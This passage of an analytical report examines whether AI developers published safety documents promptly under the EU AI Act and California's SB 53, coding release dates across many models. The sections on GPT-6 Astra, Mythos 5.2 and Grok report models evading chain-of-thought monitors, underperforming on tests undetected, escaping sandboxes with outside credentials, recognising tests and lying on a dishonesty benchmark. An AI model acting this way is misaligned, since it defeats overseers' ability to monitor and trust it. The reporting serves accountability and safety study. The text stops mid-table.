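By the autumn of 2026, developers often gave a small group of trusted organisations access to their strongest models before the public, as with Mythos Preview in the spring. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card on the first day of its restricted stage. Google very probably published Gemini 4 Argon's model card only when that model's restricted stage ended, 13 days after it began. The Commission had been able to fine companies since 2 August, and SB 53 had applied since January, so the date on which a staged release began now mattered legally.

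| Release (2026) | First outside access | First safety document | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | September | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 2 September | Same-day |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 September (restricted) | No separate card in Google's index | None found |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September (restricted) | 3 September | Same-day |
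| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | Late September | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September (restricted) | 13 October | Late, 13 days (probable) |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October (restricted) | None in Google's index by 5 November | Not coded |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | By 10 November | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |
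| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Partner preview before 9 November | By 12 November | Lag unknown |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | By 19 November | Same-day (probable) |

Only five of the twelve releases have records reliable enough to classify, too few to tell whether developers were becoming more punctual. The table also uses slightly broader inclusion criteria than the earlier ones. It includes GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, which were not their developers' strongest models but came close to the flagships on many tests. It still omits smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

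SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the launch of Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September, and Google DeepMind gives the same date for the model's card. Google had released its previous language model three weeks earlier. At that pace, the company was still saving effort by referring readers to older documents. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card points to the 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations and for the rules on acceptable use.

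### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to customers in its Daybreak programme and other selected organisations, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported. OpenAI published two safety documents that day. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the full account, and the *Safety overview* (2026) is a shorter page that opens with the same summary.

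Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI published this assessment on the day the first customers got the model.

OpenAI also published a less flattering finding. It monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Other results were better, including a simulation of more than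 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

OpenAI then changed the card several times:

| Date | Change to the card |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Explained which alignment tests it had built after training, and added limitations |
| 9 September | Rewrote the section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a comparison chart |
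| 22 September | Corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions |
| 22 September | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and noted updates to some alignment tests |
| 29 September | Added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |

OpenAI's dated list of changes improves on Google's habit of editing cards without saying so. It also shows how much a document published on launch day can still change. The health results were wrong for the first 19 days because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, which customers deciding how far to trust an autonomous agent would have wanted to read at launch.

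The appendices replace the separate addenda of 2025. Readers no longer have to follow references through four or five documents, but to find GPT-6 Luna's safety results they have to know to look at the back of Astra's card.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Eleven days after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, accused OpenAI of having broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported this on 14 September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The accusation rests on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirement for a public safety framework.

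In it, OpenAI undertakes to assess each new model in four categories and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. The categories are:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the system

OpenAI has promised to apply safeguards for each tier. Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The cards also had no sections corresponding to the four categories.

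OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra "critical", as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices align with particular regulatory requirements.

That explains why the cards are organised around the Preparedness Framework, but not why the tiers are missing. If OpenAI promised a tier for every model, it can't withdraw the promise by describing the document as an explanation of something else. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, points out that SB 53 lets developers choose their own rules and then requires them to follow them.

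The omission may matter little for hacking, since readers already know that Astra is at the top of OpenAI's other scale. It matters more for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. OpenAI could answer that Astra's card has a good deal on the subject under other names, including the results on sabotage and evading monitors. Those results are useful, but readers have to decide for themselves how worrying they are, whereas a tier would have committed OpenAI to a judgement and to the matching safeguards.

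OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would fulfill a promise to assign tiers, though outsiders couldn't check. But SB 53 counts a model evading control as a catastrophic risk, so if OpenAI assessed Astra for that risk, the card should have included a summary of the assessment.

The card was still on time. It was public on 3 September, and its lag would remain zero even if OpenAI added the tiers a year later. The accusation is about what OpenAI left out, which can't be detected by comparing release and publication dates. A lawyer might argue that an incomplete report isn't the report the law requires, so OpenAI missed the deadline. But on that reading, almost any omission would count as lateness, and the dates would no longer measure anything in particular.

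OpenAI's four categories are also the four main risks that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assess. Google organised much of its next safety report around the same four risks.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but gave it only to members of its Fairwind Program, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Google had started the programme four weeks earlier. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited access for governments and trusted partners to the company's most advanced cyber defence tools.

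Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about the model's safeguards, appeared two hours later. Google DeepMind dates the 14-page model card to the same day. The cover of the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives only the month, October 2026.

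| Document | Days from restricted launch (30 September) | Days from wide release (13 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, 14 pages | 13 (probable) | 0 |
| Safety report, 217 pages | Between 1 and 31, most likely 13 | Most likely 0 |

The 13-day figure for the card is only probable, because Google's index gives the date of the last update and an earlier version could have been online since September. That seems unlikely, because the card, as Mowshowitz summarises it, lists the Gemini app, the API and Google's AI Mode among the places where people can use Argon, and Google had not yet opened those to the public at the restricted launch. If the safety report's printed date is correct, the report cannot have been published on 30 September.

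Argon's card was late by the definition used throughout this report, which makes 30 September the first day of outside access. Google would presumably say it was on time. OpenAI made a similar argument about deep research in February 2025, when the system card also came out with wider access.

Google has a better excuse than OpenAI had with deep research. OpenAI offered deep research to anyone who paid for a subscription, while Google chose which organisations joined Fairwind. A full report published on 30 September would also have described safeguards that were about to change. In the statement quoted by The Indian Express, Google said it would collect feedback from "early testers" and adjust the guardrails before opening access more widely, while taking part in voluntary testing with the US government.

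But the restricted stage was also when information about the model's abilities was hardest to get. Google reports that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching two critical capability levels, one for substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks and one for biological information that could contribute to severe harm. It also could not rule out that the model was approaching a separate threshold for undermining or evading human oversight. Most of these findings would probably have been true two weeks earlier, because they concern the model's capabilities. Google could have published them in a short notice on 30 September and released the long report later.

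The long report was a large change from the brief summaries in Google's cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Its table of contents lists chapters on weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The first three each include a section on independent outside testing, which had been Google's weakest subject. The report also includes new assessments of how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind and of the model's own tendencies. Google wrote that it was expanding its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and the risks called for more public accountability.

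Mowshowitz approved of the report's length but found it frustrating because he had no way to judge what its scores meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. According to the model card, the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", which is not very informative unless readers know the thresholds.

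### Carbon, Neon and the cyber versions

Google repeated the staged launch two weeks later with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it called its strongest model. Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reports that some Fairwind members got the model on 28 October while Google continued to test its safeguards. General access followed on 10 November, according to Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供。複数エージェントによる開発作業にも対応* (2026), so the restricted stage again lasted 13 days.

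Carbon's documents are harder to date. By 5 November, eight days after outsiders began using Carbon, Google DeepMind had added a card for a video model to its index but none for Carbon. Google may have published a document elsewhere, or waited for the wide release on 10 November, as it seems to have done with Argon. If it waited, the lag was again 13 days.

A missing document would matter more for Carbon than for most models. Google claimed that Carbon had leading results in finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws. It had just conceded that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability for Argon. Because Carbon was the stronger model, Argon's report would be a poor substitute for one about Carbon.

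Google released the general version of Gemini 4 Neon first, on 18 November, to developers, business users and paying subscribers, according to its launch post, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched* reported that a version for cyber defenders would reach Fairwind members in the following days. El Balad's *ثورة في عالم البرمجة .. جوجل تكشف عن Gemini 4 Neon*, published by 19 November, cites benchmark scores from an official model card, which suggests that Google published the card at launch. The reporter could have taken the scores from Google's launch post, which also includes them, and called it a model card, but Google's record with earlier models makes same-day publication likely.

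The specialised versions are less well documented. On 2 September, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber alongside the ordinary 3.8 Flash, which shares its technical foundation. Google's index has no separate card for the cyber version. In July it had been unclear whether outsiders could use the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, but Fairwind members did have access to the new one. The ordinary model's card may partly apply to the cyber version, but it would be a much better guide to that version's general knowledge than to its hacking ability, which is what Google built it for and where its safeguards matter most.

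### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic handles specialised access differently. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. A single system card covers both, so people with access only to Fable can still read what the less restricted Mythos can do.

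The card was public by 12 November, when Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a news report from launch week, also quotes it. The card therefore came out within three days of the general release, and probably on the same day.

The release has no code because Denar also reports that selected partners had been using Fable 5.2 in preview for some time. On launch day, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced a mathematical proof it had obtained with an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that the model was Fable 5.2. If it was, at least one company was using Fable 5.2 for its own research before the card appeared, and that use would be hard to classify as testing. The preview's start date is unknown, so the lag could be from a few days to several weeks.

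Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that outside groups also tested the model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design. In its own tests, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

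The improvement looks large, but Anthropic also found that the new models suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Because Anthropic published promptly, Mowshowitz could challenge one of its conclusions within the week. He thought the company should have found that the model had crossed its second autonomy threshold, which concerns AI speeding up AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate was for a newer internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability. He accepted Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed the higher biological threshold,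 but complained that the company never says what result would count as crossing it.

### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September, around the time it cancelled the launch of the larger GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on one software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost. It also repeats OpenAI's finding that Sol made no attempts to bypass an automated safety review. OpenAI evidently published some safety results around the launch, but this one finding isn't enough to determine when it published a system card.

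The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) dates to 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the company's first public model to reach "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

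Sol was rated "critical" even though OpenAI markets it as the cheaper model for everyday work. The flagship first reached that level only in September. A definition of major releases that covers only the more expensive models would now miss some of the most dangerous ones.

OpenAI also had a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, by 10 November. A headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes the model as able to find and exploit security flaws.

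### Which deadlines a regulator could enforce

The EU and California would treat a staged launch like Argon's differently. If Google supplied Argon to a Fairwind member in Europe on 30 September as part of its business, the Model Report was due to the AI Office that day, or by 21 October with the Code of Practice's extension. A Model Report prepared on the same timetable as Google's public report would have comfortably met the later deadline.

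California allows no such extension. If Argon took more than 10^26 operations to train and the restricted launch counted as deployment, the public report was due on 30 September and Google probably missed the deadline by 13 days. Google's phrase "early testers" suggests that the law's exception for evaluation might apply. But Flynn describes Fairwind as a way for governments and partners to use Google's tools for defence, and Google set a price for Argon at the restricted launch. Neither fact is decisive, but a defender that uses a frontier model to repair its own software benefits more from the arrangement than a tester would.

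Model Reports are confidential, so public cards can't show whether Google or OpenAI met the EU deadline. There is also no obvious sign in this period that the threat of fines made developers publish documents sooner. OpenAI had already published GPT-5's card on release day in 2025, and Google had done the same for Gemini 3 Pro, but not for Argon.

In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. To bring a case over OpenAI's missing tiers, the state would have to decide what the company had promised in its framework. A case over Argon would require it to decide whether a trusted partner is a tester or a customer.

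## xAI, Meta, Mistral and Chinese developers: who changed and who did not

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code of Practice and probably all fall under California's SB 53, so comparing them with one another shows little about the effect of either rule. Comparing other developers is more useful because different combinations of the rules apply to them.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. The list does not include Meta or four leading Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai.

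SB 53 has no such list, and outsiders usually can't check whether a developer meets its training threshold. The best evidence is for xAI, whose *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December, the day before the law took effect. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes the framework as written to comply with that law. The evidence for Meta is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) names Meta among five companies that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but Meta could have been responding only to the European ones.

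| Developer | Signed the Code? | Covered by SB 53? | Evidence on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | In part | Probably | Framework written for the law |
| Meta | No | Probably | Framework updated as deadlines approached; training totals unconfirmed |
| Mistral | In full | Unclear | Training totals unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai | No | Unclear | Training totals unconfirmed |

Even for xAI, the evidence shows only that the company expects the law to apply to it. Any particular Grok model could still be below the threshold.

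### xAI

xAI was behind its rivals before any of these rules applied. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that covered only unspecified future models, and it set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed that deadline, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline*.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing a safety document. In an hour-long demonstration, Musk called the model smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported. He and his team didn't mention that Grok had made antisemitic statements the day before. The programmer Willison (2025) noticed that the model card was missing, and *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that it was still missing eight days after the launch.

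xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. An earlier version could have existed, but AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes the card as the company's first and reports that it came out together with the finished framework, which xAI published that August. The delay was almost twice as long as those for OpenAI's deep research and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

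| Release | First outside access | First safety document | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Late, 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |
| Grok 4.1 | Day unconfirmed | 17 November 2025 | Not coded |
| Grok 4.20 | Day unconfirmed | 7 April 2026 | Not coded |
| Grok 4.3 | Before July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Not coded |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Late, 6 days |
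| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | By 13 August 2026 | Same-day (probable) |
| Grok 4.7 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not coded |

The August framework's one clear deployment rule was that a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, and listed its dishonesty rate as 71.9% in the model card.

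xAI gave two reasons for releasing it anyway, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes in its LessWrong version. The model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4, meaning skills that serve both legitimate work and misuse, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The first reason is relevant to weapons, but the second is poor. As Gallagher points out, the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do. A programmer also has good reason to care whether an agent is lying when it reports that it has tested some code.

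In the week Newsom signed California's new law, SB 53, Drew suggested in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI should take note, since the largest companies would soon have to follow their own policies. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on the same test, just inside the limit.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) both reuse a refusal test from the Grok 4 card. This is different from relying on a predecessor's document, because xAI ran the old test on each new model. Readers can compare one Grok with the next, although they can't inspect the questions, which xAI keeps private. Neither release has a code, because the first day of access is unconfirmed.

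### Grok 4.5 under California's law

xAI released Grok 4.5 six months after SB 53 took effect. Users of Cursor, a programming tool, got it on 8 July 2026, and xAI launched it publicly the next day with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). SpaceX had bought xAI in February, and xAI now also uses the name SpaceXAI. The cover of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after people outside the company first got access to the model.

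The six-day figure is not certain. Park's article appeared on Forkast, a site that calls its reporters "minds", which suggests Park may be an AI system. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also has a second version with an unconfirmed date. If that version came first, the delay could be shorter.

If the dates are right and xAI used more than 10^26 operations to train Grok 4.5, this looks like a clearer breach of SB 53 than Google's delay with Gemini 4 Argon. Google first gave Argon to organisations it had chosen, and could argue that they were testers. Grok 4.5 was on sale to anyone inside another company's product, and the law has no grace period. xAI may have published the required information on another page, but that page would also have needed to include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Now that SpaceX owns xAI, xAI and its affiliates very probably earn enough together for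 it to count as a large developer.

xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, so it also had to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report if it released Grok 4.5 in Europe as a model with systemic risk. Whether it sent one on time isn't public.

The card that eventually appeared gives its "primary purpose" as detailing the model's capabilities, and starts with ten coding tests. It also includes a fair amount about safety. Grok 4.5 reproduced known software vulnerabilities in 80.4% of tasks with its safeguards off, compared with 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests when testers used tricks to get around its refusals.

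xAI also tested how well Grok could help build its successors, for instance by debugging the computers used for training. The Future of Life Institute had complained that xAI published no data on AI research and development, though it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before this card came out. Other developers treat this ability partly as a danger, because AI that speeds up AI research could outrun the people supervising it. xAI lists "enabling AI research" among its goals and presents the results as a measure of usefulness.

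The card's contents page has no section on outside testing, a subject that SB 53 requires large developers to address.

xAI was quicker with its next model. 9to5Mac reported the release of Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* was online by 13 August, so any delay was a day at most.

### Meta

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, reporters complained that its model card was thin. Meta then reorganised its AI research, and on 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from the new unit (Kahn, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is 157 pages long and dated 28 April, so it was probably published 20 days after the model.

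| Release | First outside access | First safety document | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | Late, 20 days (probable) |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Gradually, from April 2026 | 3 June 2026 | Lag unknown, at most 56 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Same-day |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Not coded |

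Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), dated 8 April, points the other way because it says that full results "are available" in the safety report. But that wording comes from a copy from late May, by which time Meta could have updated the post. AllMind's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, a summary of a second launch-day post, says that Meta "will issue" the report. AllMind is an aggregator and a weak source, but its wording fits the printed date.

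Meta gave users some safety information on the first day. It wrote in its launch post that Muse Spark fell within "safe margins" for every severe risk it had measured, given how it was deploying the model. It also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found the model more likely to recognise tests than any other model Apollo had observed. The second post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), introduced a new safety framework and explained what the safety reports would contain.

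Neither post mentions the most serious finding, that Muse Spark had likely reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats before the company added safeguards. The phrase "safe margins" was accurate only for the model with its safeguards, and only the report showed how much depended on them.

The report also describes weaknesses that would have mattered to early users. When another AI system attacked Muse Spark over several turns and adapted to its answers, 44.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. In a test of prompt injection, 11.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.0% or less for the three rival models Meta tested.

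Meta explained that most of the attacks on agents weren't yet possible in its own app because they required users to connect outside tools. But on launch day it also opened a private preview to selected software developers, who could have been building agents with those connections. The report's finding that the risk was acceptable applies to the model's use inside Meta's own assistant.

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, praises Meta for separating the danger a model poses without safeguards from the danger that remains with them. This lets readers ask whether the safeguards are strong enough. Samadi also warns that a very comprehensive document can make readers confident before they understand its limits.

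Its value is clear beside xAI's card for Grok 4.5. On three tests of biology and chemistry that both companies reported, Grok scored higher than Muse Spark, but xAI reached a much more relaxed conclusion:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 65.5% | 49.7% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 87.3% | 85.6% |
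| Developer's conclusion | "Sub-threshold" | "High risk" before safeguards |

The companies may have set up the tests differently, and Meta also relied on harder tests that xAI didn't report. But a customer who read only xAI's card would not have guessed that another developer thought a model could score lower on these tests and still pose a high risk.

It is less clear whether Meta broke SB 53 than whether xAI did. Meta has not published the total computing power used to train Muse Spark, and it says its new methods match the abilities of a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computing power. As training becomes more efficient, a strong model could stay below a threshold based only on the number of training operations. Meta's launch posts also included some of what the law requires from large developers, such as a brief summary of the risk assessment and some account of outside testing.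 Those few paragraphs could have brought Meta close to meeting the legal deadline, even though the public waited 20 days for the results.

Meta handled its longer-thinking mode better than OpenAI had handled o3-pro. It published a separate document, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for Contemplating mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Meta tested the mode in all three of its severe-risk areas and concluded that the risk categories hadn't changed. systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* dates the report to 3 June, eight weeks after Meta began a gradual release. Outsiders can't easily tell how many people were using the mode by then.

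Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) carries the same date. The new model again reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control, but this time readers could learn this on release day. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), but it is unconfirmed whether a safety report accompanied it.

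Meta refused to sign the voluntary Code, but the AI Act still applies to it. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), which evaluates how well developers meet one of the Act's public duties, examines Meta's summary of its training content, last updated on 8 July. The summary doesn't replace a safety report, but it shows that a company can reject the Code and still publish what the Act requires.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

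The available records are too poor to code any release from Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were prominent enough for Meta to use them as comparisons in April 2026. It is unconfirmed whether their developers published safety documents with them, though they may have. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba is more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that Z.ai is more transparent than its Chinese rivals.

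The institute's reviewers still gave all four companies they rated in this group (they didn't rate Moonshot) an F for risk assessment, which covers how thoroughly a developer tests its current flagship model. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. Mistral came last of the nine companies overall, although it had signed the whole Code.

Mistral's result is less contradictory than it seems, because the reviewers had to judge it on public information. Model Reports are confidential, and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral may have told the regulator much more, but a business choosing between it and a rival can't see those disclosures.

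Some of the most useful public figures on the Chinese models come from Meta. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta asked several models to help with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. It recorded how often they refused:

| Model | Developer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 7.7% |
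| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 99.6% |

Meta competes with all six developers, and the comparison is somewhat uneven. Meta could reach the American models only through services with extra defences, while it tested the Chinese models without them. Muse Spark itself refused only 31.2% of the requests without the protections in Meta's app. But the Chinese models' results vary widely, and someone building a product on one of them would want to know how it performed.

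In a more worrying result from the same report, one of three unnamed open-source models scored 56.3 on what Meta calls "bottlenecks" for biological threats, above Muse Spark's 50.0. It also matched Muse Spark on carrying out an operation. Meta had judged Muse Spark to be high risk in this area without safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. Because Meta withheld the open model's name, readers can't tell whether it is Chinese or check whether its developer ever published a warning.

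### Which rules could reach them

SB 53 has no general exemption for foreign companies or for models that anyone can download. *SB 53 FAQs*, which seems to describe an earlier draft, says large open-source developers would have to publish a model card for every frontier model they deploy, as closed developers would. The final law still counts letting outsiders copy a model as deployment.

The law could still fail to cover most of these developers, because efficient training or a shortage of chips may keep their models below the threshold. Start-ups that don't count as large developers would have to disclose only basic facts about a model. Alibaba belongs to a very large group and almost certainly counts as a large developer, so its obligations depend mainly on the size of its training runs.

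Enforcement would also be difficult. California's attorney general would have to establish how much compute a company in Beijing or Hangzhou had used in training, and that company may have no staff in the state. If Californians were using the model through an American hosting company, it would be unclear what a penalty against the original developer would achieve.

The EU rules cover more models than California's because their training-compute threshold is a tenth as high. DeepSeek or Alibaba would have to evaluate any model above that threshold and reduce its risks, whether or not the company had signed the Code. If either company refused to hand over documents, the Commission could now restrict the model's sale in Europe. The Commission has more leverage over a developer that sells through its own European service than over one whose model files are already on thousands of computers.

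Mistral has promised more than the Chinese companies, because its signature commits it to a Model Report for any model with systemic risk. But none of this would make a safety report public, so Mistral could meet every European deadline and still be listed as "none found" for each of its releases.

### Did the newly bound developers become prompter?

xAI and Meta are the two developers here that SB 53 probably covers, and both published sooner as 2026 went on. xAI went from 42 days late with Grok 4 to six with Grok 4.5 and at most one with Grok 4.6. Meta went from 20 days late with Muse Spark to same-day publication with Muse Spark 1.1.

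These five coded releases come from two companies, and only Grok 4 came out before the law took effect. Two of the other four were late, so if the law made these companies more punctual, it didn't do so immediately. xAI also began improving more than a month before Newsom signed SB 53, when it published its first model card.

The comparison with developers outside the law fails because there are no coded releases from Mistral or the Chinese companies. They may have been as slow in 2026 as in 2025, or improved as much as xAI did.

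The Future of Life Institute's grades are a rough substitute, because they cover most of the same companies over time. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F, so the two companies that SB 53 probably covers moved in opposite directions. Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek fell from D to F, Z.ai fell from D to D−, and Alibaba stayed at D−. But the grades cover far more than publication, including military work and the treatment of whistleblowers, and the evidence behind them predates xAI's and Meta's summer documents.

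Confirmed release and publication dates for a few 2025 and 2026 models from Mistral, Alibaba or Z.ai would be enough to begin a proper comparison.

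## Law, reputation, competition or rising risk: testing the explanations

Before the EU duties began on 2 August 2025, 6 of 11 major releases had a safety document on the day of release. Since then, 18 of 24 have. This improvement may not be an effect of the law. The share was highest in the last five months of 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone, and it fell slightly in 2026. Almost all of the overall improvement also came from one company, OpenAI.

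### The count

There are 35 coded releases from five developers. In the counts below, releases coded "same-day" or "same-day (probable)" count as prompt, and those with a late document, a predecessor's document or no document count as gaps.

| Period | Prompt, all developers | Prompt, without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January to 1 August 2025 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| 2 August to December 2025 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
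| January to 1 August 2026 | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Since 2 August 2026 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is in the first row because Google released it the day before the EU duties began. Leaving out Anthropic changes little because only three of its releases have a code, and all three were prompt.

Splitting the same releases at each legal date gives:

| Legal date | Before | After | p | Without Anthropic: before | After | p |
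|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
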